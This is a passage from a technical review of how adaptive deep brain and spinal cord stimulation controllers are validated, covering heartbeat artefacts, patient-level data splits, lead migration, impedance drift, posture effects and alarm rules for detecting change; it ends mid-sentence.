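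Disease progression is the hardest change to sample. Merk and colleagues made their recordings in the weeks after surgery, before therapeutic stimulation began. Their patients had shown motor signs for 4 to 19 years, so they were at a range of stages, but they also differed in other ways. The only direct test is to follow individual patients for years. For reinforcement-learning controllers, *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026) reports that most validation so far has been in simulation, with limited testing over time in people.

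### Signals that imitate beta

*Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator was placed in the left side of his chest to protect his tennis forehand. His team chose a peak at 11.7 Hz as the control signal. The recording showed regular spikes from his heartbeat at 89 per minute, and in single-threshold mode these spikes repeatedly triggered stimulation.

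In one suggested quick check, the clinician looks for spikes that match the pulse, then asks the patient to raise both arms. If the spikes shrink, they probably come from the heart, because raising the arms moves the stimulator away from it. Holding a deep breath has a similar effect. Day-long logs can hide this contamination, since heart activity and beta both fall at night and rise with exercise.

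An earlier study had to discard 6 of 16 recordings because of the same contamination, according to *Removal of Electrocardiogram Artifacts From Local Field Potentials Recorded by Sensing-Enabled Neurostimulator*. The contamination can also appear late. *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals* describes patients with leads in the thalamus. Four of them, half of those with newer leads, had heartbeat artefacts, which first appeared around month 15 in three cases. Those leads pass through a fluid-filled space in the brain, so the rate may differ for Parkinson's targets, but a six-month test could still miss the problem.

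Engineers can add known amounts of heartbeat signal to a clean recording, as Silvi, D'Onofrio and colleagues did at 11 levels in *Real-Time ECG Artifact Removal for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) to compare four ways of removing it. In their patients, contamination typically ranged from −10 decibels, where the heart signal has a tenth of the brain signal's power, to +5 decibels, where it has about three times as much. Template subtraction, which averages the heartbeat's shape and subtracts it from each beat, took about 10 milliseconds and kept beta power within 12% of its true value at these levels. Two of the other methods were more aggressive but too slow for real-time use.

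An error of 12% at a beta reading of 25 is 3 units, which would use up the invented controller's whole tolerance. The simulated test also included only three patients, because the researchers needed recordings that had no heartbeat in them at the start.

Stimulation also creates artefacts. If too much of a pulse reaches the recording circuit, the circuit saturates and may trigger the controller falsely. The risk depends on amplitude, impedance and how well the recording contacts match, according to *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology*. In that study, the maximum current, 2.5 to 3 mA, was about half the level that causes this problem with the worst-matched contacts. Changes in amplitude can also disturb the reading, so in ADAPT-PD's single-threshold mode the device by default ignores the signal for 550 milliseconds after each change.

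Movement is harder to simulate. Silvi and colleagues excluded two of their 20 patients because of movement artefacts. Dyskinesia is involuntary movement that often comes with too much levodopa or stimulation. If it caused an artefact that resembled beta, the controller could raise the amplitude in a patient who was already over-treated. Sleep spindles, at roughly 11 to 16 Hz, fall within the frequency window that ADAPT-PD used. They come from the brain, so a heartbeat filter will not remove them. Distinguishing them from disease-related beta requires overnight recordings with a separate measure of sleep stage.

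### Splitting by patient and by date

Engineers fit a learned controller on training data, choose between versions on validation data and measure the final version on test data. The test score is a reliable estimate of performance on new data only if the test data had no influence on the earlier steps. This is easy to get wrong with brain recordings, because engineers cut long recordings into short windows and may then shuffle them, which can put windows from the same recording in both the training and test data.

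If 30-minute windows start every 2 minutes, neighbouring windows share 28 minutes of signal. Randomly assigning 20% of windows to the test set leaves 96% of test windows with at least one near-copy in the training data, because the chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A program that copied the label of the most similar training window would score very well but might be useless in a new patient.

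Information can leak between training and test windows even when they don't overlap, because a drug state lasts for hours. *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) used recordings from three patients for initial training and refined the model on a fourth, with a simulated response to stimulation. It left a gap of 3,000 samples, or one minute at 50 samples a second, between the fourth patient's training data and the 200-second test set. The training and test data for that patient therefore probably came from the same drug state.

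Some splits are stricter but still don't test a model on new people. *SPIRE* (2025), a model of recordings from people with dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions), was trained on 80% of the data from each hemisphere and tested on the other 20%. Merk and colleagues (2026) left out one hemisphere at a time for their main scores. Fourteen of their 16 patients had implants that recorded from both hemispheres at once, so the training data could include the same person's other hemisphere during the same hours. They report that leaving out both hemispheres did not significantly lower accuracy, but 16 patients give little statistical power to detect a drop.

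A safer procedure, with invented numbers for 40 patients, is:

1. Assign 30 patients to development and 10 to testing before anyone analyses the recordings. Keep both hemispheres and all visits of a patient together, and include each implant target in both groups.
2. Choose features, models and settings by leaving out one development patient at a time. Repeat every fitted step without that patient, including any scaling of the signal.
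3. If the controller needs calibration, use each test patient's first three days, skip the fourth, and test on days 5 to 18. Test again after a year.
4. Lock the controller, run it once on the test patients, and report every patient's score as well as the average.

The second step also guards against choosing a method on the test data. Merk and colleagues compared several machine-learning methods on their 16 patients, chose the best, and reported its scores in the same patients. The resulting bias is probably small because they compared so few methods, but it grows with the number of options tried.

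### What 10,000 windows are worth

Windows from one patient resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a window from somebody new. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of windows per patient, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between patients. Dividing the total number of windows by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent windows.

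Suppose a team has 10,000 windows from 8 patients, or 1,250 each, and the within-patient correlation ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 1,249 × 0.1 = 125.9, so the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 125.9, or about 79 windows.

| Patients | Windows per patient | Total windows | Equivalent independent windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 79 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 80 |
| 16 | 625 | 10,000 | 158 |
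| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 386 |

With 8 patients and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80, so doubling the recording time adds almost nothing. Recruiting twice as many patients would double the effective sample size.

If the controller classifies 80% of the windows correctly, treating them all as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. With 79 independent windows, the margin is about 9 points. The result also depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between windows from the same patient, which 8 patients are too few to estimate precisely. The same data would be equivalent to 27 independent windows if ρ were 0.3, and to 385 if it were 0.02. The formula assumes that all windows from a patient are equally similar, although windows close together in time are more alike.

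Even 79 is too high for judging whether the sample includes unusual patients. If one patient in ten has a feature that makes the controller fail, a random group of 8 has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of including no such patient. The team would need 29 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Choosing combinations of conditions

Five daily conditions with three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing each combination for ten minutes would take more than 40 hours per patient.

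Pairwise testing, a common shortcut in software engineering, covers every combination of any two factors' levels at least once. It relies on the assumption that most failures require only one or two specific conditions. Five factors with three levels each have 90 pairs of levels from different factors, and the following 11 runs cover all of them.

| Run | Levodopa | Activity | Amplitude (mA) | Added heartbeat | Time of day |
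|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Lying | 2.0 | None | Morning |
| 2 | Off | Sitting | 3.0 | +5 dB | Afternoon |
| 3 | 30 min after dose | Lying | 2.5 | +5 dB | Evening |
| 4 | Full effect | Sitting | 2.0 | −10 dB | Evening |
| 5 | Full effect | Walking | 2.5 | None | Afternoon |
| 6 | 30 min after dose | Walking | 3.0 | −10 dB | Morning |
| 7 | Off | Walking | 2.5 | −10 dB | Evening |
| 8 | Full effect | Lying | 3.0 | −10 dB | Afternoon |
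| 9 | 30 min after dose | Walking | 2.0 | +5 dB | Afternoon |
| 10 | 30 min after dose | Sitting | 3.0 | None | Evening |
| 11 | Full effect | Sitting | 2.5 | +5 dB | Morning |

The runs take under two hours, but they miss most combinations of three conditions. One missed combination is full levodopa effect, 3.0 mA and a strong heartbeat artefact. It could be the most dangerous for over-treatment, because the artefact raises the reading when the patient needs the least stimulation. The team should use its hazard list to add such worst cases by hand. It should also add a longer run that covers a night's sleep, which doesn't fit into ten minutes.

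Pairwise testing can't make up for having too few patients of a particular type, because investigators can't assign a disease subtype or implant target to a person. ADAPT-PD had 17 patients with pallidal leads and 13 whose main symptom was tremor. If the two traits were unrelated, only three or four patients would have had both, so a trial would need to recruit such patients deliberately to support a claim about them.

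### Decoders tested on unseen patients

*Pre-trained Transformer-models using chronic invasive electrophysiology* (Merk, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) describes a foundation model, which first learns general patterns from unlabelled data and then adapts to a particular task. The researchers used 24 days and 5 hours of DBS recordings from the same 16 patients as the 2026 study. They hid two-minute segments and trained the model to fill them in, then trained a small added network to predict the wrist sensor's scores.

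The researchers rightly repeated the whole pre-training for each patient, leaving out that person's data. The predictions correlated with the sensor's scores at 0.35 ± 0.28 for slowness and 0.18 ± 0.17 for dyskinesia, where 1 would be perfect. Squaring these averages suggests that the model explained roughly 12% and 3% of the variation. If the patients' correlations followed a bell curve, one or two of the 16 had a negative correlation for slowness, meaning that the predictions tended to fall when the sensor's scores rose.

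The paper reports 11,935 half-hour sequences, but 581 hours contain only 1,162 separate half-hours, or 2,324 if each hemisphere is counted separately. The sequences must therefore overlap. Because the data were split by patient, overlapping sequences did not end up in both the training and test sets, but the count is a poor measure of how much independent evidence there was.

The 2026 decoders used hand-designed signal features and many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They did better, with these average correlations:

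| Symptom | Brain surface and DBS lead | DBS lead alone | Beta power alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Tremor | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Dyskinesia | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.30 |

The middle column is the most relevant to today's implants, because the surface electrodes aren't approved for long-term clinical use. The gain over the 2025 model is hard to interpret, because the newer scores come from tests that left out hemispheres instead of patients, and the researchers had smoothed the sensor's scores over time. The sensor is also an imperfect reference, since its slowness score correlated at only 0.57 with neurologists' ratings before surgery.

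All these recordings came from patients with stimulation switched off. Scafa and colleagues' decoders lost much of their accuracy when patients were on stimulation and levodopa, so the 2026 decoders may do worse in a working loop. Decoders trained across patients failed in that study and did worse than personal ones in the tremor study. The task may be one reason for the difference. Slowness changes over minutes to hours, so a decoder can average out noise over that time, whereas a decoder for walking or reaching has to be right within a moment.

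Data from more patients would probably help. *DIVER-1* (2025), a foundation model for recordings from inside the skull, improved more reliably from more recordings and longer training than from a larger model. *Processing of invasive neurophysiology data for machine learning based brain signal decoding* describes decoding movement in 56 patients from Berlin, Pittsburgh, Beijing and Washington without individual training. With data from several hospitals, a team can run a harder test by leaving one hospital, with its own surgeons and equipment, out of training.

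At current levels of accuracy, a decoder that works on average may still fail in a particular patient. A clinic could run the decoder for two weeks without letting it control the stimulation, compare its output with wrist sensor readings and a symptom diary, and switch on automatic control only if they agree.

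## Testing for electrode movement and tissue change

A decoder that agrees with a wrist sensor for two weeks has been tested only with the lead and tissue as they were in those weeks. Over the following years the lead can slip or break, scar tissue forms around its contacts, and the brain can shrink. These changes can alter the current that reaches the nerve fibres, the signal that reaches the recording circuit, or both. In an adaptive device, an error in the recording also causes an error in the dose. Denison and Morrell put the expected life of an implant at more than a decade, which is longer than a trial can run before approval. Engineers therefore have to use patient data to estimate the size of each change and reproduce it when they test the controller.

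### The first three months

Opening the skull lets fluid out and air in, and the brain sags. According to *Comparison of dural puncture and dural incision in deep brain stimulation surgery*, this brain shift is greatest at the end of the operation and reverses over days to weeks as the air disappears. The lead may bend as the brain moves back. Martino, Darbin and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Plasticity of the Brain and Deep Brain Stimulation Lead*, tracked this bending in 13 patients, scanning them straight after implantation, at 24 to 48 hours and at seven days. Seven days is too short to cover a recovery that can take weeks.

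The evidence on how far this moves the contacts is mixed. *The Related Factors and Effect of Electrode Displacement on Motor Outcome* cites studies in which more air was associated with more displacement, and warns that displacement could affect the choice of contact and settings in the first months. *Indirect Targeting of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Guided by Stereotactic Computed Tomography* cites a study in which up to 35 millilitres of air caused no significant displacement. In its own patients, motor improvement did not depend on the volume of air, but only one had more than 35 millilitres.

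Some leads have contacts that face in different directions, so rotation matters too. *Local anatomy, stimulation site, and time alter directional deep brain stimulation impedances* (Olson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports an average rotation of about 20 degrees between a scan during surgery and one soon after, in 19 patients. For comparison, one contact spans 90 degrees. In the seven patients scanned again more than a year later, the leads had not turned significantly further.

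The recorded signal changes much more than the lead's position does. Inserting a lead disturbs the tissue, which can temporarily relieve symptoms even without stimulation. *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power* (Behnke, Peach and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 33 people with Parkinson's disease, taken in up to four sessions over as long as 44 months, with medication and stimulation off. Within 12 days of surgery, beta power averaged 13% of its level at three months. If a clinician set the invented DBS controller's target at 25 units in the first two weeks, the same patient's resting reading could be about 190 by three months, and the controller would hold the amplitude at its maximum.

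Behnke and colleagues recommend waiting up to three months before setting thresholds. They took no measurements during that period, so their data don't show when the signal settles. This uncertainty also affects the decoders of Merk and colleagues, because their recordings date from those weeks.

The frequency of the beta peak moves as well. An adaptive device usually tracks a band about 5 Hz wide centred on the peak, so a shift of more than 5 Hz takes the peak out of the band altogether. Behnke and colleagues counted the peaks that moved that far or vanished:

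| Period after surgery | Largest beta peak | Low-beta peak (13–20 Hz) | High-beta peak (21–35 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 months | 57% | 38% | 43% |
| 3 to 12 months, patients also recorded at surgery | 27% | 27% | 33% |
| 3 to 12 months, patients also recorded after 18 months | 33% | 32% | 21% |
| 12 months to 18 months or later | 29% | 58% | 12% |

High-beta peaks look like the safer choice after the first year, although the 12% figure represents 3 of 24 hemispheres. Each recording lasted about 20 seconds, so some of the shifts may be moment-to-moment variation.

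Stam, van Wijk and colleagues (2025) reported a more reassuring result in *Long-term consistency of aperiodic and periodic physiomarkers in subthalamic local field potentials*. They recorded 12 patients twice, about 137 days apart, and all 24 hemispheres had at least one beta peak that matched within 2.5 Hz across the two recordings. But each hemisphere had between two and three peaks spread over a 22 Hz range, so randomly placed peaks would also produce at least one match in most hemispheres. With a tolerance of 0.67 Hz, only 14 hemispheres (58%) had a match. The power of the matched peaks was fairly consistent, with an agreement score of 0.76 (1 is perfect) at rest with stimulation off.

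### Lead migration, fracture and atrophy

*Postoperative lead migration in deep brain stimulation surgery* (Morishita, Hilliard and colleagues, 2017) compared two scans of each of 138 leads. The first scan came about four weeks after surgery, to let brain shift resolve, and the second usually came months later. The tip had moved 2.2 mm on average, including measurement error. Seventeen leads (12.3%) had moved more than 3 mm, the distance between neighbouring contacts on the lead model used. The causes included surgical error, repeated head movements in dystonia, and "twiddler's syndrome", in which the implanted case turns in its pocket and pulls on the wires. Dystonia patients whose leads had migrated did worse, and the trend was similar in Parkinson's disease.

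The rate was 3 of 80 leads from 2002 to 2007 and 14 of 58 from 2008 to 2011, so it probably depended on the technique and hardware in use at the time. Some patients also had the second scan because their results were disappointing, which would inflate the overall rate of 12%. That figure is at best a rough guide for other hospitals.

A migrated lead stimulates different fibres and records from different cells. If the lead has slid up by exactly one contact spacing, the next contact down sits where the original contact was, and a clinician can switch to it. A controller that can change only the amplitude cannot make that correction.

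Wires also break. *Impedance Problems and Their Causes* (Fortmann, Zawy Alsofy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 601 DBS patients at one German hospital. Eighty-three had an abnormal impedance at some point, and 25 (4.2%) needed surgery to correct it, 13 of them within two years of implantation and 23 within six. Other studies it cites report fractures in 4% of electrodes, or in about 5% a year. A broken wire stops or interrupts stimulation at its contact and replaces the recording with noise. A short circuit diverts current away from the tissue.

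Much slower changes are harder to count. *Atrophy and Other Potential Factors Affecting Long Term Deep Brain Stimulation Response* (Martinez-Ramirez, Morishita and colleagues, 2014) describes three patients who developed new side effects or lost benefit after long-term follow-up. The fluid spaces in their brains had grown, and the third ventricle had widened by 120%. The team selected these patients because they had problems, so the series cannot show how often such changes occur.

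### Scar tissue and impedance

Scar tissue forms around the contacts in the first weeks. *Chronically Implanted Intracranial Electrodes* describes impedance rising rapidly over that time and then levelling off, with larger rises where the scar is thicker. Scar and fluid around a contact can also reshape the electric field, so the same current may activate a different volume of tissue (*Deep brain stimulation as neuroimmune-metabolic modulation in Parkinson’s disease and beyond*, 2026).

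After that, the direction of impedance change depends on whether the contact is in use. Over the first year, Olson and colleagues found that impedance fell by about 2.4 ohms a day at active contacts and rose by about 1.0 ohm a day at unused ones. Satzer, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Brain Stimulation Impedance Decreases Over Time*, left out the first six months and found that impedance fell by only 27 ohms a year at 79 electrodes whose settings had not changed. An earlier estimate of 80 ohms a year came from patients whose settings did change, which may explain part of the difference.

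Impedance behaves differently in other implants. In 191 people with the RNS System, it changed early and was then stable over a median of 802 days, according to *Direct Electrical Stimulation in Electrocorticographic Brain–Computer Interfaces*. A test that only lets impedance rise, on the assumption that scar tissue accumulates, would miss the long-term decrease usually seen in DBS.

The effect of tissue change on the dose depends on whether the stimulator holds voltage or current constant. In a voltage-controlled device, current equals voltage divided by impedance, so the dose changes with the tissue. A current-controlled device measures the impedance and adjusts its voltage to keep the current steady.

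| Impedance (ohms) | Current at a fixed 3.0 V | Voltage needed for a fixed 3.0 mA |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.0 mA | 2.25 V |
| 1,000 | 3.0 mA | 3.0 V |
| 1,500 | 2.0 mA | 4.5 V |
| 5,000 | 0.6 mA | 15 V |

In the patients Satzer and colleagues studied, who had voltage-controlled stimulation, current rose by 0.142 mA a year, about 4% of the median. At that rate, it would rise by 0.7 mA in five years, which is most of the hypothetical controller's 1 mA range. A voltage-controlled device can't enforce a safety limit set in milliamperes unless it also measures impedance.

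Current control is the better choice for an adaptive device, but a contact may still not receive the intended current. Every stimulator has a maximum voltage. If that is 10 V, a contact at 5,000 ohms gets only 2.0 mA when the controller's command is 3.0 mA, so the device must log both the commanded and the delivered current. Current can also divide unevenly when several contacts share one source, as they do in the RNS System. If one contact is at 1,000 ohms and the other at 1,500, the first gets 60% of the current and the second gets 40%.

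Impedance has much less effect on the recorded beta power. A recording amplifier draws almost no current, so a few hundred extra ohms hardly change the voltage it measures. Behnke and colleagues cite repeated findings that impedance fluctuations did not track long-term changes in beta. A mismatch in impedance between the two recording contacts matters more, because it can increase stimulation artefacts in the recording.

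### A one-millimetre example

Suppose the lead of the invented DBS controller slips, so that the fibres it should activate and the cells that produce beta are 3 mm away instead of 2 mm. The current needed to activate a fibre grows roughly with the square of its distance r:

threshold current = I₀ + K × r²

With I₀ at 0.2 mA and K at 0.3 mA per square millimetre, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.4 mA at 2 mm and 0.2 + 0.3 × 9 = 2.9 mA at 3 mm. The distance term grows by a factor of 2.25 between 2 mm and 3 mm.

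If the recorded potential falls as 1/r², it drops to 4/9 of its former size, and its power drops to the square of that, about 0.20. When levodopa wears off, beta rises to a level that would have given a reading of 40 before the slip. The controller gets a reading of 8, well below its target of 25, and lowers the amplitude to the 2.0 mA minimum, although the fibres need 2.9 mA.

None of the exit criteria would end automatic control, because a reading of 8 is plausible and the impedance is normal. Beta would have to reach about 127 units on the old scale before the controller raised the amplitude.

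Beta comes from a region several millimetres across rather than a point, so its potential falls more slowly with distance. The last column shows a slower 1/r fall.

| | 2 mm | 3 mm, potential falls as 1/r² | 3 mm, potential falls as 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current needed (mA) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Recorded power | 100% | 20% | 44% |
| Reading when beta is high | 40 | 8 | 18 |
| Controller's response | Raises amplitude | Lowers it to 2.0 mA | Lowers it to 2.0 mA |

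The controller still moves the wrong way. The reading would stay above target only if the potential fell more slowly than about 1/r^0.6.

The example has other simplifications. The threshold formula describes one fibre and a small electrode in uniform tissue, and K depends on the pulse width and the type of fibre. Devices record the difference between two contacts, which changes differently with distance. The lead could also move closer to the source. Going from 3 mm to 2 mm would multiply the reading by five and raise the amplitude to its maximum, even though the fibres would need less.

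### Posture and the spinal cord

In spinal cord stimulation, the distance between the electrode and the spinal cord changes all day, even with breathing and heartbeat. Brucker-Hahn, Zander and colleagues (2023) recorded ECAPs from 56 patients in *Evoked compound action potentials during spinal cord stimulation*. The current at which an ECAP first appeared was 65.7% lower when patients lay on their backs than when they sat, and the ECAP grew 178.5% more for the same increase in current.

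Measurements of what patients feel show a smaller effect. In *Postural changes in spinal cord stimulation perceptual thresholds*, 95% of 42 patients needed more voltage, mostly 11% to 25% more, to feel stimulation when sitting or standing than when lying down. One possible reason is that the ECAP also has to travel further to the recording contacts, so more fibres must fire before it becomes visible. That can't be the whole explanation, because *The Evoked Compound Action Potential as a Predictor for Perception* (Pilitsis, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2021) found that the ECAP and perception thresholds moved together across postures in 14 patients. It also found differences of up to 5 decibels, a factor of 1.8, within nominally the same posture. Tests should cover the larger range.

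A rough model shows how much activation can vary while the ECAP stays constant. Suppose the ECAP is proportional to N ÷ r², where N is the number of active fibres and r is the distance from the cord to the recording contacts. If r increases from 2 mm to 3 mm and the controller holds the ECAP constant, N has to rise by a factor of 2.25. If the ECAP is instead proportional to N ÷ r, N has to rise by a factor of 1.5. The patient would get more activation sitting up than lying down, while the device's log would show a constant ECAP.

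Brucker-Hahn and colleagues confirmed the general point in a computational model with fluid layers of 2.0 and 4.4 mm between the cord and the lead. Marks and colleagues say this is why patients may not feel consistent tingling when they shift posture, and that designers should compensate for it.

In *ECAP-Controlled Closed-Loop Spinal Cord Stimulation for Chronic Nonsurgical Refractory Back Pain* (2025), the device kept the ECAP within about 3.5 microvolts of target in clinic tests at 12 months, but the number of active fibres could still have varied with posture.

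Posture can also make the loop unstable, and tests on seated patients alone can miss this. The simple ECAP rule changes the current by k times the error. If the ECAP grows by g microvolts per mA, each pulse multiplies the remaining error by 1 − k × g. With k = 0.02 mA per microvolt and g = 40 when the patient sits, the multiplier is 0.2, and the error quickly shrinks toward zero. When the patient lies down, g rises to about 111 and the multiplier becomes −1.2, so the error changes sign and grows with every pulse until it hits a limit.

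Lowering k to 0.0072 brings the multiplier back to 0.2 when the patient is lying down and makes it 0.71 when sitting. Ten pulses then reduce an error in the sitting position to about 3% of its original size, which takes a fifth of a second at 50 pulses a second.

### The test plan

The plan below imposes these changes on a simulated patient. The sizes of the changes come from the clinical studies, but the pass criteria are invented. The last row applies to the ECAP device and all the others to the DBS controller.

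| Perturbation | Size | Basis | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from surgery | Beta power rises from 13% to 100% over 90 days | Behnke and colleagues | Device stays on continuous stimulation until a clinician sets the target after day 90 |
| Peak shift | Beta peak moves by more than 5 Hz, or vanishes, over 9 months | Behnke and colleagues | Alert within 30 days of the peak leaving the band |
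| Lead migration | 3 mm towards or away from the target, suddenly and over 9 months | Morishita and colleagues | Alert before the patient has spent 14 days at 0.3 mA or more from the amplitude needed |
| Broken wire | Jump from 1,000 to over 5,000 ohms, steady and intermittent | Fortmann and colleagues | Fallback mode within 30 seconds |
| Short circuit | Drop to below 300 ohms | Fortmann and colleagues | Fallback mode within 30 seconds |
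| Slow impedance drift | 27 ohms a year downwards for 10 years | Satzer and colleagues | Delivered current within 5% of the request, with no fault alarm |
| Early impedance drift | In one year, down 880 ohms at a used contact and up 365 at an unused one | Olson and colleagues | Delivered current within 5% of the request at either contact |
| Posture change | Fluid layer changes between 2.0 and 4.4 mm within a second | Brucker-Hahn and colleagues | Number of active fibres within 20% of its intended value, with no growing oscillation |

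Single perturbations are easier to handle than combined ones. A lead that slips from 2 mm to 3 mm cuts beta power by 7 decibels, to a fifth, but does not reduce the heart's electrical signal. Relative to the brain signal, heartbeat contamination therefore rises from -10 to -3 decibels, or from +5 to +12. The 12% error that Silvi and colleagues reported for template subtraction applies only up to +5 decibels. The team should therefore test lead migration together with heartbeat contamination and with a peak shift.

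The speed of a change matters as well as its size. If an electrode slips 3 mm in one day, the record shows a visible step. The same slip spread over nine months averages about 0.01 mm a day, and a device that keeps updating its baseline may never flag it.

Finally, the team repeats the whole plan on simulated patients with the changes accumulated over, for example, one, three, five and ten years. The simulated drift in impedance has to level off, because a steady fall of 80 ohms a year would take an impedance of 719 ohms, the median in Satzer and colleagues' patients, below zero in nine years.

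To simulate years of use, the team can give each of 1,000 simulated patients a separate history drawn from the measured rates. About 120 would have a lead migration over 3 mm, and about 40 would have an impedance fault that needs surgery. The team can then report how many patients the controller under-treated and for how long, which an average score over all patients would hide.

### Detecting a change in use

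An implant can easily measure its electrodes' impedance. Fortmann and colleagues list the manufacturers' cut-offs for abnormally high impedance: 3,000 ohms for older Medtronic electrodes and Abbott systems, 5,000 for newer Medtronic leads and 9,999 for Boston Scientific. A value below 300 ohms usually means a short circuit.

How impedance changes over time can also help identify the cause. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* reports that a sudden rise suggests a broken connection and a gradual change suggests scar tissue, but that the link between impedance and recording quality is only partly understood. Fortmann and colleagues describe an exception, in which a cyst at the target caused a sudden fall in one patient's impedance. Impedance checks will also miss most migrations, because a lead in the wrong place can have a normal impedance.

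Signal-quality tests check for readings the body could not produce, such as a negative ECAP amplitude, or for outside interference. Marks and colleagues mention interference from airport scanners, theft detectors and induction cooktops. These tests would not catch the slipped lead either, since a reading of 8 is normal for a patient whose levodopa is working. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, would miss it for the same reason if it examined one reading at a time.

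After a slip, readings stay low day after day. Change detection compares recent daily averages with a baseline. Suppose the device takes the natural logarithm of each day's average beta power, and that this varies from day to day with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.8. A fall in beta power to a fifth of its baseline is then a shift of about 2 SD. The table compares four alarm rules for that shift and for a smaller one of 0.5 SD. The calculations treat days as independent and assume that a change begins at the start of an averaging period.

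| Alarm when | False alarms a year per 1,000 patients | Average delay, 2 SD shift | Average delay, 0.5 SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day is 2 SD below baseline | 8,300 | 2 days | 15 days |
| One day is 3 SD below baseline | 490 | 6 days | 161 days |
| A 7-day average is 3 standard errors below | 70 | 7 days | 150 days |
| A 28-day average is 3 standard errors below | 18 | 28 days | 77 days |

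If 120 of the 1,000 patients had a migration in a year, the most sensitive rule would produce 8,300 false alarms alongside the real ones, and the clinic would soon ignore them all. The 7-day average detects a large shift five days later than that rule but cuts false alarms by more than 99%. The 28-day average detects small shifts sooner than the 7-day average, so a device could run both.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that days are independent, but an infection or a change of drugs can lower beta for a week. If the correlation between days in the same week is 0.3, the 7-day rule produces about 1,900 false alarms a year instead of 70. Engineers therefore need to set alarm limits from long recordings of real patients.

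The baseline also has to stay fixed. If beta drifts down steadily by 2 SD over 400 days, two successive 28-day averages differ by only 0.14 SD, about half the random error in that difference. A device that compares each month with the last would therefore miss the drift, but one that compares each month with a baseline taken after the third month would detect it.

An alarm shows only that the signal has changed. Comparing beta across contacts may help find the cause, because a lead that slides along its axis should shift the pattern from one level to the next. But Behnke and colleagues found that the level with the strongest beta changed in about a fifth of leads between sessions after the first three months. Some of those leads may have moved, but a changed pattern alone does not prove migration, so a scan is needed to confirm it.

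### Recalibrating and retraining

The simplest correction is to rescale the signal by its long-run average. In the one-millimetre example, multiplying the reading by five would restore it from 8 to 40, and the controller would raise the amplitude to its 3.0 mA ceiling, just enough for fibres that need 2.9 mA. But if the disease doubled a patient's beta over two years, the same correction would halve the readings and hide the patient's decline. Beta alone does not show whether the lead has moved or the disease has changed, so a clinician should approve each rescaling after checking symptoms.

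The RNS System already adjusts some of its thresholds automatically. Marks and colleagues explain that its line-length detector can compare a short recent window with a long-term baseline. If scar tissue halves the signal, the values for both windows fall and their ratio stays the same. This works for seizures because they are brief. In Parkinson's disease a patient can be slow for hours, and a baseline that adapted over hours would also adjust to the change the device should treat.

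Some researchers want the stimulator to predict such changes. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* (2025) uses recordings from four patients to forecast beta power over months, as a step towards implants that tune themselves. Three of the patients preferred adaptive stimulation, and the fourth chose continuous stimulation because it controlled his tremor better. An accurate forecast of beta power would not show that using it to retune the stimulator helps patients, and four patients are too few to reveal the rarer failures that the test plan covers.

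For learned controllers, Marks and colleagues recommend that a fall in accuracy automatically trigger an alert, a human review or a return to a validated fallback mode. Accuracy is hard to monitor at home because the device rarely has the correct answer to compare with. The clinic could repeat the two-week comparison with a wrist sensor once a year and after every alarm. If the decoder has deteriorated, engineers can retrain it outside the body. The new version should pass the full perturbation plan before anyone loads it, since a decoder fitted to the lead's new position may handle the next movement worse than the old one did.

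Most of this has not been tested in people. Behnke and colleagues and Stam and colleagues measured how the signal changes over time, but only in short clinic sessions and without an adaptive controller acting on it. No published study appears to have followed a learned controller through a documented lead migration, or compared scheduled retraining with retraining after an alarm.

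## Testing on simulated patients and on the bench

The perturbation plan includes tests that would be unsafe in a person, such as repeating a 3 mm lead slip a thousand times. Engineers run these tests on a computational patient model, a set of equations that takes the stimulation as input and calculates how the body's signal responds. A controller can run against the model for simulated years before a clinician switches it on in a person.

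### Building a simulated patient

Many learned DBS controllers have trained on a network model of the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the subthalamic nucleus and the pallidum. The model calculates the voltage of individual nerve cells. For a cell in the subthalamic nucleus, the equation that Gupta and colleagues use amounts to this:

C × (rate of change of voltage) = background current + stimulation current − current from the outer pallidum − the cell's own leak, sodium, potassium and calcium currents

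C is the capacitance of the cell's membrane. When the voltage rises far enough, the cell fires and affects the cells connected to it. Similar equations describe the two parts of the pallidum and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Reducing the background current to the pallidum imitates the loss of dopamine in Parkinson's disease. The simulated pallidal cells then fire in a beta rhythm, and strong, fast stimulation suppresses it.

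These models are small. *Model-Based Design of Closed Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controller using Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Naumann and colleagues, Duke University, 2020) used ten cells per region, because earlier experiments with far more cells had shown almost the same behaviour. Researchers had also checked the model against live rats.

The network provides an error index, which no clinic can measure. The simulated cortex sends the thalamus about 14 pulses a second, and in a healthy brain each thalamic cell fires exactly once within 25 milliseconds of each pulse. The error index is the number of wrong responses divided by the number expected. In two seconds, ten cells should produce 280 responses to 28 pulses, so 28 wrong responses give an error index of 0.1.

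A much simpler model leaves out the cells and describes only beta. For the invented DBS controller, which updates every five seconds, it could be:
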